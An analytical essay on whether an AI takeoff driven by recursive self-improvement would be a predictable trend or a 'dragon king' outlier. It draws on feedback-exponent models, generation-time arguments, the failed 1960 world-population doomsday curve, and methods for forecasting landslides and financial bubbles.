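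The condition is harder to meet if research also requires experiments. Suppose research effort is L^s E^(1−s), where E is the computing power used for experiments and s is the weight of labour. If E is fixed, the exponent becomes 1 + sλ − β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With s at one third and the more favourable λ of 0.8, the exponent is only 0.77.

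Whether the third premise holds depends on the reference population. Kremer's model already had a loop in which better technology produced more researchers, so compared with the whole of human history, AI would bring back an old mechanism in a faster form. Compared with the growth of AI or any other modern technology, the mechanism would be new. I think the second comparison is fairer to the dragon-king view, because Kremer's loop has largely stopped in rich countries.

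### A smooth path through the threshold

If the exponent changed from 0.5 to 1.3 overnight, the growth curve would have a kink. Erdil avoids this by having the exponent rise gradually, so that growth moves smoothly from diminishing returns below 1 to hyperbolic growth above 1. He had too little data to estimate how quickly the exponent would rise.

A simplified model of such a path is dA/dt = 0.2A^r, where A starts at 1 and r starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 a year.

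| Year | Exponent r | Capability A | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 18% |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 7.5 | 1.25 | 4.6 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 14 | 75% |

Capability goes to infinity before the end of the twelfth year. Yet the fifth year, when r passes 1, does not stand out in the record. Growth is then back at its initial rate and is changing slowly.

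Crossing the threshold changes the path's long-run behaviour in kind, even if the path and the exponent r are both smooth. If r stopped rising at 0.95, half a year before the crossing, growth would keep slowing forever. If it stopped at 1.05, half a year after the crossing, capability would reach infinity about 95 years later.

### The nuclear pile

The nuclear pile that Yudkowsky describes in Yudkowsky and Christiano works similarly, with the multiplication factor m in place of r. It also shows how a small change in a parameter can create a separate population of events.

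Suppose each fission causes a random number of others, following a Poisson distribution (the standard one for independent chance events) with an average of m. Some chains of fissions die out quickly and others last longer. The mathematics of branching chains gives these results:

| m | Chains that die out | Average number of fissions in those chains | Chains that never die out |
|---|---|---|---|
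| 0.9 | 100% | 10 | none |
| 1.1 | 82% | 11 | 18% |

At exactly m = 1, the sizes of the chains follow a power law with exponent μ = 1/2. Above 1, many chains are still small, and they look almost the same as the small chains below 1. But a second group also appears, made up of chains that keep growing until something outside the model stops them.

Individual fissions are the same in both groups, so the second group has no new mechanism if "mechanism" means the basic physical process. It does have one if the word means amplification, in which each round of fissions is on average larger than the last. Sornette's definition is about amplification, so the pile supports the view that a gradual change can produce a dragon king.

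The parallel is limited because a physicist can observe thousands of chains and see that they fall into two groups, whereas an AI takeoff would be a single chain.

### Path and mechanism

Smoothness and novelty can occur in any combination:

| | Old mechanism | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth path** | World population between 1500 and 1960, when more people meant faster growth | A takeoff in which r rises gradually through 1 |
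| **Jumping path** | A developer trains a model with a hundred times the usual computing power, using known methods | A developer comes across a design that generalises as widely as the human brain and can improve itself |

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about which row a takeoff belongs in, but whether it is a dragon king depends on the column. Christiano, who sees AI as another step in the hyperbolic growth of the past, would put it in the top left cell. Someone could agree with him about the absence of jumps and still put it in the top right.

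### Generation time

The argument so far treats an exponent above 1 as the sign of the new mechanism. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that this sign is less reliable than it seems, because the equation ignores how long each trip around the loop takes.

Let T₁ be the time the first round of self-improvement takes, T₂ the time the second takes, and so on. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

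- The rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In other words, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum.
- Capability eventually passes every limit if the rounds continue forever.

Both conditions are necessary. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows forever, so capability stays finite at every date, however much each round adds. But if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and capability reaches infinity even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

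For example, suppose each round takes six months and raises capability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two and a half years. Growth is very fast, but capability stays finite after any number of rounds. If we model the same feedback with a continuous equation, capability reaches infinity after six months, because every gain immediately speeds up further growth.

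Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but improving the way developers train models takes months, and replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips would take decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. According to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, AI will probably automate the software loop first. The software loop has the shortest delays, while the loop through chip production has the longest because it requires new factories.

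A minimum generation time might not affect growth until late. Suppose the first generation takes 26 weeks, each generation is 10% shorter than the last, and each raises capability by 10%. Without a minimum, infinitely many generations would fit into 260 weeks. If no generation can take less than a week, the path is the same for the first 250 weeks and then becomes exponential. By then, capability is growing about 140-fold a year, compared with about 21% in the first year.

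Ord describes how a whole takeoff of this kind might go:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

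The ceiling might come from the physical limits of computing, a lack of training data or the design of the first systems, so it could be far below the limits of intelligence.

### Without a singularity

Such a takeoff could still be a dragon king without a singularity. The stress in the stretched bar described by Li and colleagues never becomes infinite, and Paris has never grown hyperbolically, yet both serve as examples of dragon kings. The takeoff would qualify if its growth were extreme and a special mechanism had amplified it.

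But then a better test of the mechanism is how much of the growth would disappear if AI stopped helping with research. The exponent isn't the right test, because in Ord's account growth is exponential in both the first and third phases, even though people drive the first and AI drives the third. He also points out that AI could make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress, and nine-tenths of it would depend on AI.

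That test can be too broad, because a new mechanism can also produce something ordinary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up part of its own development and then gets stuck on the rest. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one step to almost nothing and can't improve the other, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress might be super-exponential for a few months, with AI responsible for nearly all of it, but the total gain would still be unremarkable.

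A lack of computing power could have a similar effect. Some better algorithms only help with very large training runs, so an AI might discover them long before anyone has enough chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and computing power. If computing power is fixed at 100, better algorithms raise capability until it reaches 10,000 and do nothing after that.

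An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, without improving much at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. The growth might then be an outlier in the history of algorithmic progress but not in the history of economic growth.

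### Automation by degrees

If AI takes over research gradually, critics can object that no point separates one population from the other. AI already helps with research, and it will help somewhat more next year. Anyone who divides the record into growth driven by people and growth driven by AI has to choose where to put the boundary.

The equation does have a threshold. If a is the weight of AI labour in research and people supply the rest, the exponent is 1 + aλ − β. It exceeds 1 once a passes β/λ, which is 62.5% when λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. Growth can keep accelerating on its own above that level, but below it depends on adding more people or computing power.

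But much of the acceleration can come before the line. If the number of human researchers grows by 10% a year, progress eventually settles at these rates:

| Weight of AI in research | Eventual growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 160% |

A takeoff could therefore become extreme before it could sustain itself. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic made a case for the safety of its systems. METR (2026) reviewed that case and criticised it for missing the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

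So the objection is right that the record can't be sharply divided, but a new mechanism could still be at work. Sornette only requires that the mechanism be less than fully active in ordinary events, and in Amitrano's computer model of rupture the dragon kings also appeared gradually. But this makes "dragon king" a matter of degree. If AI already accounts for a fifth of progress, it is also partly responsible for the ordinary growth that people want to compare with the takeoff.

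### Sornette on AI

The dragon king might also be what a takeoff leads to, as the snap of the bar is the outlier rather than the rise in stress. Sornette's own comments on AI mostly fit this reading. According to Hinssen, in *Dragon Kings, AI and the Opportunity Hidden Inside Uncertainty*, an account of an interview with him, he is writing a book on dragon kings with a chapter on AI, and he expects three of them:

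- **A crash.** Investors have put far more money into AI than it can soon repay. Sornette is certain that a serious crash is close but won't give a date.
- **A payoff.** The data centres, research and skilled people that remain after the crash become the basis of new industries, which typically takes one or two decades.
- **A new role for humanity.** People stop being the most intelligent beings on the planet.

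He says the dot-com bubble produced the first two. At its peak, people needed only 5% of the fibre-optic cable that companies had laid, but the rest later became useful to firms such as Google and Amazon. Both the crash and the later benefit can happen without AI improving itself, so they don't help us classify a takeoff.

The third is more relevant, but Hinssen presents it as a set of open questions rather than an event of measurable size. Sornette expects a "singularity" around 2050, give or take twenty years. He means a qualitative change in the pace of everything, which he doesn't regard as a catastrophe. That comes close to calling the acceleration itself a dragon king, but the account is an interviewer's paraphrase and includes no test of whether AI's growth is an outlier.

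A crash, the first dragon king, could delay the third, a hyperbolic takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for much of their research with investors' money rather than revenue, so a crash might cut off the computing power that the feedback loop needs.

In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey draws a stronger conclusion from Sornette's work. He suggests that transformative AI might come from a mechanism that doesn't appear in the current trajectory, in which case fitting curves to that trajectory couldn't predict it. That may be true of some unforeseen discovery, but it describes recursive self-improvement poorly, because people have discussed that mechanism since Good and there is evidence that it has already begun.

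### Evidence that the loop is active

AI companies use AI in research much more than they used to. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. He guesses that the last increase came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure showing that the share of research computing power used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months.

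Spending measures an input, though, and some measures of output are not much better. Engineers at Anthropic ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This doesn't mean that research is eight times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the people reviewing code from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now hold up the process. If writing code once took half the time and now takes none, the whole process is only twice as fast.

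Researchers' own estimates of the speed-up vary. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff estimated it was about fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, while technical workers in a METR survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR had similar doubts about the staff survey in Anthropic's February report, citing the small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

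There is also some evidence about judgement, which may be harder to automate than coding. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 made better decisions than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether all this is enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

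- **The return to research**, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's model it equals λ/β. They estimate that both have tripled each year, which makes the return 1.
- **The effect of capability on research effort.** They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, and ask how much one more point raises research effort.
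- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

The product has to exceed 1. With their numbers, each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

To see how close AI companies are to the threshold, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. If AI now makes them four times as fast, research has sped up by 9% per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. This is below the 15% threshold, which would have required a speed-up of about ninefold. A twofold speed-up, the top of METR's range, works out at 4% per point.

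The result depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms have improved, and each implies a different threshold. The table assumes that research effort tripled every year. The third column gives the exponent r, assuming that AI does all the research, λ is 1, and experiments are not a bottleneck.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research, λ/β | Exponent r under full automation | Speed-up needed per point |
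|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.80 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 1.12 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 1.52 | 7% |

On the preferred estimate, even full automation would only bring r to exactly 1, the border between exponential and hyperbolic growth. On the highest estimate, the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported would already be above the threshold for hyperbolic growth. The available data can't rule out either estimate.

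The 9% is also an average over the whole period. If research became twice as fast over the first 12 points and twice as fast again over the last four, the average would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, so it matters a great deal how much of the speed-up is recent, but nobody has published the figures that would settle this.

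Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the effect by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a measure of how much more useful AI gets with each point. Older studies put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3, so companies would have to spend between half and all of their research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

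In a note for METR (2026), two of them stress that their calibration is "very loose". They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out the money that better AI brings in, which companies can use to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop and the links between fields of research. Growth can then explode even if software research alone couldn't sustain it. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The equations are continuous, like those Ord criticises, so a minimum generation time would remove the singularity,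 but it could still leave several years of super-exponential growth. The starting point is more uncertain, since fully automated software research is well beyond anything the 2026 figures show.

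## How forecasts from hyperbolic curves have fared

People used hyperbolas to predict dates long before anyone fitted one to AI. The best-known forecast gave a date on which world population would become infinite, and that date has passed. Engineers and volcanologists extrapolate similar curves to estimate when a slope will collapse or a volcano will erupt, and Sornette uses them to predict when financial bubbles will end.

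### World population

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

N = K/(t* − t)^α

Here N is population. In the best fit, K was 179 billion, t* was in November 2026 and α was 0.99. The curve solves the equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + 1/α, so r was 2.01, almost the same as in Kremer's later model. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* gives the margin of error on the date as 5.5 years either way.

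The reasoning also resembled Kremer's. Fruit flies in a jar compete for food and space, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. Von Foerster and his students thought people were different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population would then be better at overcoming the limits of its environment and would grow faster.

They were confident partly because the forecast extended a record of nearly 2,000 years by only 4%. Measured in doublings, however, the extrapolation was enormous. On their curve, population had doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1958. It would have to double another five times by the middle of 2024, and then infinitely many times in the last two and a half years.

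Critics pointed out that the doubling time can't fall below the nine months a pregnancy takes, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). The curve therefore had to fail eventually, but this limit is weak. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the curve reaches infinity, so the doubling time would have reached nine months only in the spring of 2025, with about 120 billion people alive. The population stopped following the curve long before that, for some other reason.

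Another critic, Harold Dorn, wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but demonstrating it took about three decades. The table compares the curve with steady growth of 2% a year, roughly the actual rate in 1960.

| Date | The 1960 curve | Steady 2% growth from 1960 | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion |
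| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 5.8 billion | 5.5 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.6 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 9.8 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 10.7 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 11.3 billion | about 8.3 billion |

The last population figure comes from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), published a month before that date.

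The curve's early record impressed people. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who says that it consistently beat conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s because those kept underestimating growth. In 1994, about halfway to the date, population was still ahead of schedule, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

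But on a hyperbola with r = 2, the first half of the remaining time contains only one doubling. A forecast of steady 2% growth, which had the advantage of starting from the true 1960 figure, predicted that doubling about as well and was much closer in 1980. So the three good decades hardly tested whether growth was hyperbolic. The next three decades did test it, and by 2024 the hyperbolic curve was nearly eight times too high, while the steady-growth forecast was about 30% too high.

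### When the forecast began to fail

Accounts of when population diverged from the hyperbolic curve differ by decades. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says it began to diverge in the 1960s. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence became evident in the late 1970s. Other accounts give 1993.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates the growth rate from the number of people. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, at 2.3% in 1963 by IBTimes UK's figures and at 2.1% in 1968 by the figures used earlier. On the curve, it would have kept rising, from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 2.9% in 1993. Actual growth was faster than the curve's in 1960, at 2.0%, but slower by 1980, at 1.8%. Population was already above the curve, though, and stayed above it until about 1993.

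Someone who looked only at the number of people would therefore have noticed the problem about thirty years after growth began to slow. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography were still citing the equation in the 1980s, usually uncritically, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

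Growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children. IBTimes UK mentions better access to contraception, women's education and employment, and the growth of cities. Some governments also used force, with compulsory sterilisation in South Asia and a one-child policy in China.

Von Foerster and his students had called for people to halve the birth rate, and it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. It is hard to say whether their paper contributed, or how seriously they meant the forecast date, which fell on von Foerster's birthday. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the paper with a straight face and never wrote about human population again. If he meant the forecast as a warning, he wanted it to fail. Its failure still shows that people can remove the feedback that a hyperbola depends on.

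### Later fits and the moving date

Johansen and Sornette returned to the question in 2001 with population data up to 2000. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), they tried three blow-up dates and found the best-fitting exponent for each.

| Assumed blow-up date | Fitted α | Feedback exponent r |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.88 | 2.14 |
| 2040 | 1.01 | 1.99 |
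| 2050 | 1.14 | 1.88 |

Yakovenko considers all three values of α close enough to 1, given the scatter in the data. A small change in the exponent therefore moved the date by a decade. Another fit, in *Hominid evolution* (2010), matched the data before 2000 with a date of about 2040. This put the forecast date about 14 years later, as one would expect if growth was falling behind the curve.

*A Compact Mathematical Model* finds that world output from AD 1 to 1973 followed a different, "quadratic" hyperbola, in which output is proportional to 1/(t* − t)². That corresponds to r = 1.5, close to the 1.55 in Roodman's projection. The median date in that projection, 2047, is still ahead.

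Yakovenko refitted the population curve with data up to 2023 and found that it reaches infinity in 2030, which appears to confirm the 1960 forecast. But he also found that this hyperbola applies only after about 1700. Before then, population followed a slower curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1700, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A forecaster in 1690 could have fitted a curve well to the whole record and still have been wrong about the date by 1,100 years.

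Birchenall gives an example of the opposite error. Someone extrapolating Neolithic growth in 200 BC would have expected today's population by the year 1000. These examples make a claim in the 1960 paper look optimistic. Von Foerster and his students calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, given their equation and the population estimates of his day. But he would have had to know the form of the curve in advance, including an acceleration that lay 900 years in his future.

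Since population can't become infinite, Yakovenko replaces the blow-up with a peak:

1/N = √((t* − t)² + τ²)/C

Here C corresponds to K in the 1960 curve. Far from t*, the curve is almost the same as the hyperbola. Close to t*, the constant τ, which Yakovenko puts at 32 years, keeps 1/N from reaching zero. The formula gives a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. Popular Science's figure of 8.3 billion is already above that peak, though the comparison isn't exact because Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly below the United Nations' figures. But the United Nations expects a much higher and later peak, of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

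Yakovenko's curve also misdates the peak in the population growth rate by three decades, even though it passes close to the population figures from 1700 to 2023. His formula implies that growth peaked at about 1.6% around 1998, but the rate actually peaked above 2% in the 1960s.

His date of 2030 is also not independent evidence for the original one, because it depends partly on how he assumed growth would stop. He explains that rounding off the hyperbola lowers the fitted curve, so the underlying hyperbola has to run above the data to compensate, which moves t* earlier. By his figures, the underlying hyperbola gives about 3.5 billion people in 1960, when there were 3.0 billion.

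### Landslides and eruptions

The same mathematics works better for a slope that is about to collapse. Let v be the speed at which the ground is sliding, and suppose it follows the hyperbolic equation with r = 2, so that dv/dt = kv². Then

d(1/v)/dt = −k

The inverse of the speed falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. An engineer can plot 1/v, draw a line through the points and read off the date. For an eruption, a volcanologist can do the same with the rate of small earthquakes. Yakovenko also plotted the inverse, 1/N, for population, because it is much easier to judge whether points lie on a straight line than on a hyperbola.

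For example, suppose a slope is moving at 1 mm a day and ten days later at 2 mm a day. The inverse of its speed has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so the line reaches zero after another ten days. If the method is working, the speed should reach 4 mm a day five days after the second reading. The engineer can use each new reading to correct the predicted date before the collapse.

The predicted date is reliable only if r is close to 2. Extending the current trend in 1/v as a straight line predicts collapse in a time of 1/g, where g is the current percentage growth rate of the speed, but the true time left is 1/((r−1)g). If the line predicts collapse in ten days, the slope will collapse in five if r is 3 and in twenty if r is 1.5. In the slower case, people who left after the first warning may have gone home before the collapse.

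Engineers can learn from earlier landslides what exponent to expect. But they will overestimate how well the method works unless they also count the slopes that sped up and then settled. Suppose 1,000 slopes speed up and 50 of them collapse. A method that warns of 90% of the collapses and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other slopes produces 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. About a third of its warnings are correct, but a study of the 50 collapses alone would find a success rate of 90%.

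Hindsight also makes it easier to fit the line. Once the slope has collapsed, an analyst knows when the final acceleration began and can leave out earlier bursts of movement that didn't lead to collapse. An engineer monitoring the slope must choose where to start the line without knowing this.

Sornette presents predictions of material failure as examples of his own, related method. Predicting when a composite sample will break under constant stress in a laboratory is easier than predicting whether a real slope will collapse.

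### Financial bubbles

Sornette's method for markets adds oscillations to the accelerating curve. In his model, traders copy one another, so rising prices attract buyers who push them up further. The logarithm of the price follows

log price = a + b(t* − t)^m × [1 + c·cos(ω·log(t* − t) + φ)]

With b negative and m between 0 and 1, the price rises ever more steeply as t* approaches but stays finite at t*. The cosine adds waves that get shorter by a constant ratio, which is why Sornette calls the pattern "log-periodic". If the ratio is 2 and one peak comes 16 months before t*, the next ones come 8, 4 and 2 months before it. In principle, the shrinking waves help a forecaster estimate t*, since gaps of 8 and then 4 months between peaks imply that t* comes 4 months after the last peak.

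The extra flexibility makes false matches more likely, because the formula has seven adjustable numbers, compared with three in the 1960 population curve. Prices also go up and down for many reasons, so a forecaster who searches for shrinking waves will sometimes find them by chance.

The group's most striking claim of success concerns the price of oil. Sornette and Ouillon say that the price was in an accelerating bubble before it collapsed in July 2008, and that Sornette and colleagues predicted the fall in a report dated June 2008. They also cite Akaev and colleagues, who say that a similar model could have predicted the fall up to a year ahead. The June report is better evidence, though it came only shortly before the fall, because its authors couldn't have adjusted the curve to fit the outcome.

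One correct forecast doesn't give a success rate. If a group issues 20 warnings about different markets, and each has a 10% chance of coming before a large fall by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one will look like a success. To rule this out, forecasters would have to register every warning beforehand, with a date and a definition of a fall, and publish the misses too. The definition matters because Sornette claims to predict the end of bubbles rather than crashes, and fewer forecasts can fail if a plateau or a slow decline also counts as an end.

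His finding that two-thirds of outlying falls were crashes after large bubbles doesn't settle the matter either. An investor who has just heard a warning needs to know what share of bubbles lead to such falls, and that could be much lower than two-thirds.

### How AI takeoff compares

According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026), the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse regards the 1960 paper as a cautionary tale. He argues that if modern warnings of catastrophe, including those about AI, are more credible, people should explain how those warnings differ from the paper. The warnings about AI differ from it in four relevant ways.

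| | Population | Landslides and eruptions | Financial bubbles | AI takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeated events** | no | yes | yes, in varied markets | no |
| **Known mechanism** | in outline | largely physical | disputed | in outline |
| **Dense measurement** | only in recent times | possible with sensors | yes | yes, on disputed scales |
| **People able to change the outcome** | yes, over decades | seldom | yes, within minutes | yes |

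An AI takeoff most resembles population growth. Both are single events, so a forecaster can't test the method on earlier cases or learn from them what exponent to expect. It also isn't clear that r would exceed 1 for AI, so there may be no blow-up date to predict.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, also argues that the forecast failed because the link between growth and population broke. AI might replace that link by turning money into researchers. If so, the forecast's failure isn't evidence that hyperbolic growth is impossible. But a curve fitted to the years before AI takes over research could miss the takeoff, just as a curve fitted to the years before 1700 misses the Industrial Revolution.

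AI forecasters' clearest advantage over von Foerster is better measurement. Most of his 24 estimates were guesses about distant centuries, whereas developers test new AI models every few months. A slowdown like that of the 1960s might show up within a year or two if forecasters watched the growth rate as well as the level. They would still have to choose a scale, since a measure such as METR's time horizon can rise sharply without any wider acceleration.

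A forecast of AI progress can also affect its timing because people respond to it, whereas a landslide forecast doesn't change how the rock moves. Markets respond in a similar way, since traders who believe that a crash will come in June may sell in May and bring it forward. A credible AI forecast could delay a takeoff by leading governments to restrict research, or hasten it by leading companies to race ahead. Population growth slowed through the decisions of hundreds of millions of families, but a few companies control most of the computing power for frontier AI research, so a deliberate halt or speed-up could happen much faster.

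The population record gives a rough idea of when a hyperbola might stop fitting. On a hyperbola with r = 2, the time left until t* equals the time the total would take to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) at the current rate. Yakovenko expects the pattern to break once this time is comparable to a human lifespan, because the process can't run faster than the lives of the people in it. The population growth rate began to fall about sixty years, or two human generations, before t*. If one generation of AI research took six months, the equivalent point would come a year before t*, with capability growing at about 100% a year. By this analogy, which rests on a single case, capability could accelerate greatly even if the predicted date passes as uneventfully as 13 November 2026.

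## How predictable the takeoff would be on each answer

Whether a takeoff will happen, when it will happen, and how far capability will rise before it levels off are separate forecasts. Similarly, a geologist can be sure that a volcano will erupt again without knowing when, or how much ash it will release. Whether we call the takeoff a trend or a dragon king matters a great deal for predicting whether and when it will happen, but hardly at all for predicting how far capability will rise.

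### Whether it happens

If the takeoff is a trend, past growth is direct evidence that it is coming. Roodman's model implies that output will almost certainly explode eventually, but only if the model continues to hold. A forecaster who gives that a 30% chance, and who sees no other route to a takeoff, should put the probability of a takeoff at about 30%.

If the takeoff is a dragon king, growth from before AI joined the research is weak evidence for or against it. Its probability depends on whether AI can take over the research, and whether the resulting gains then outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) argues from "preliminary evidence" that the gains could be large enough. Its 22 authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

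The paper cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research, according to 董's Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. These are values of λ/β, not of the feedback exponent r. They correspond to an r of 1.17 to 1.47 if AI does all the research, λ is 1 and experiments are not a bottleneck. That range is above the threshold, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' preferred estimate put r at exactly 1. The paper also acknowledges that hardware shortages, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could prevent an explosion, as InfoCom reports in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

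Evidence from years of ordinary growth does little to settle the question. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the two men's search for near-term predictions they disagreed on. Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected the same until a sudden catastrophe, so they agreed about almost every year before it. It took them another three months to find a bet, on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025. People who disagree about whether takeoff would be a dragon king have the same difficulty while AI contributes little to research.

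### When it happens

A forecaster who believes in the trend gets the date by extrapolation, using the formula

time left = 1/((r−1)g)

Suppose capability is growing by 20% a year. The table gives the time left for several exponents and the growth rate each implies for five years ago.

| Feedback exponent r | Growth rate five years ago | Time left to blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.3% | 10 years |
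| 1.2 | 16.7% | 25 years |
| 1.05 | 19.0% | 100 years |
| 1 | 20.0% | no blow-up |
| 0.8 | 25.0% | no blow-up |

With perfect records, one could read r off the middle column. But if the records put growth five years ago at 17%, give or take three percentage points, r could be anything from 1 to 1.43, and the blow-up could come in as little as 12 years or never.

Because the formula divides by r − 1, errors in r matter most when r is close to 1. If r is 1.5, an error of 0.05 either way puts the date between 9 and 11 years from now. If r is 1.1, the same error puts it between 33 and 100 years away. Roodman could give a margin of only 16 years because his fitted exponent was well above 1.

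The predicted date becomes more precise as it approaches, because the error is a constant share of the time left. With r between 1.45 and 1.55, that share is about 10%, which is a year when ten years remain and five weeks when one year remains.

Even a perfect curve may predict only when a metric will reach a given value, and not what an AI will be able to do at that point. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued the existing trend on one perplexity benchmark. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* says that someone could extend that line to estimate when a model would reach a particular score, but nobody knew which score would be low enough for a model to invent superweapons. Yudkowsky remarks that people could predict such thresholds if they had already watched the same thing happen on a few other planets.

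Christiano replies that he is happy to predict gradual change in revenue, jobs or any other measure his critics care about, and that he is sceptical of the objection if they can't name one. It is reasonable to ask them for a measure, but predicting when AI will take over research still requires knowing how that measure relates to AI's ability to do so, and there is no earlier takeoff to learn this from.

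If the takeoff would be a dragon king, no one could predict its date using data from before its mechanism switched on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that, on current trends, the research effort of AI systems grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Suppose total research effort is the sum of the two, and AI's effort is currently 1% of people's. Total effort is then 1% higher than it would be without AI, a difference too small to find in any record of progress. At these rates, AI's effort would equal people's about 17 months later.

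A forecaster extrapolating total progress would have had no reason to expect this, even though AI's contribution had risen from 0.04% to 1% of people's contribution over the previous year. So forecasting a dragon king requires tracking the feedback loop, especially the returns to research, the share of research that AI does and the generation time.

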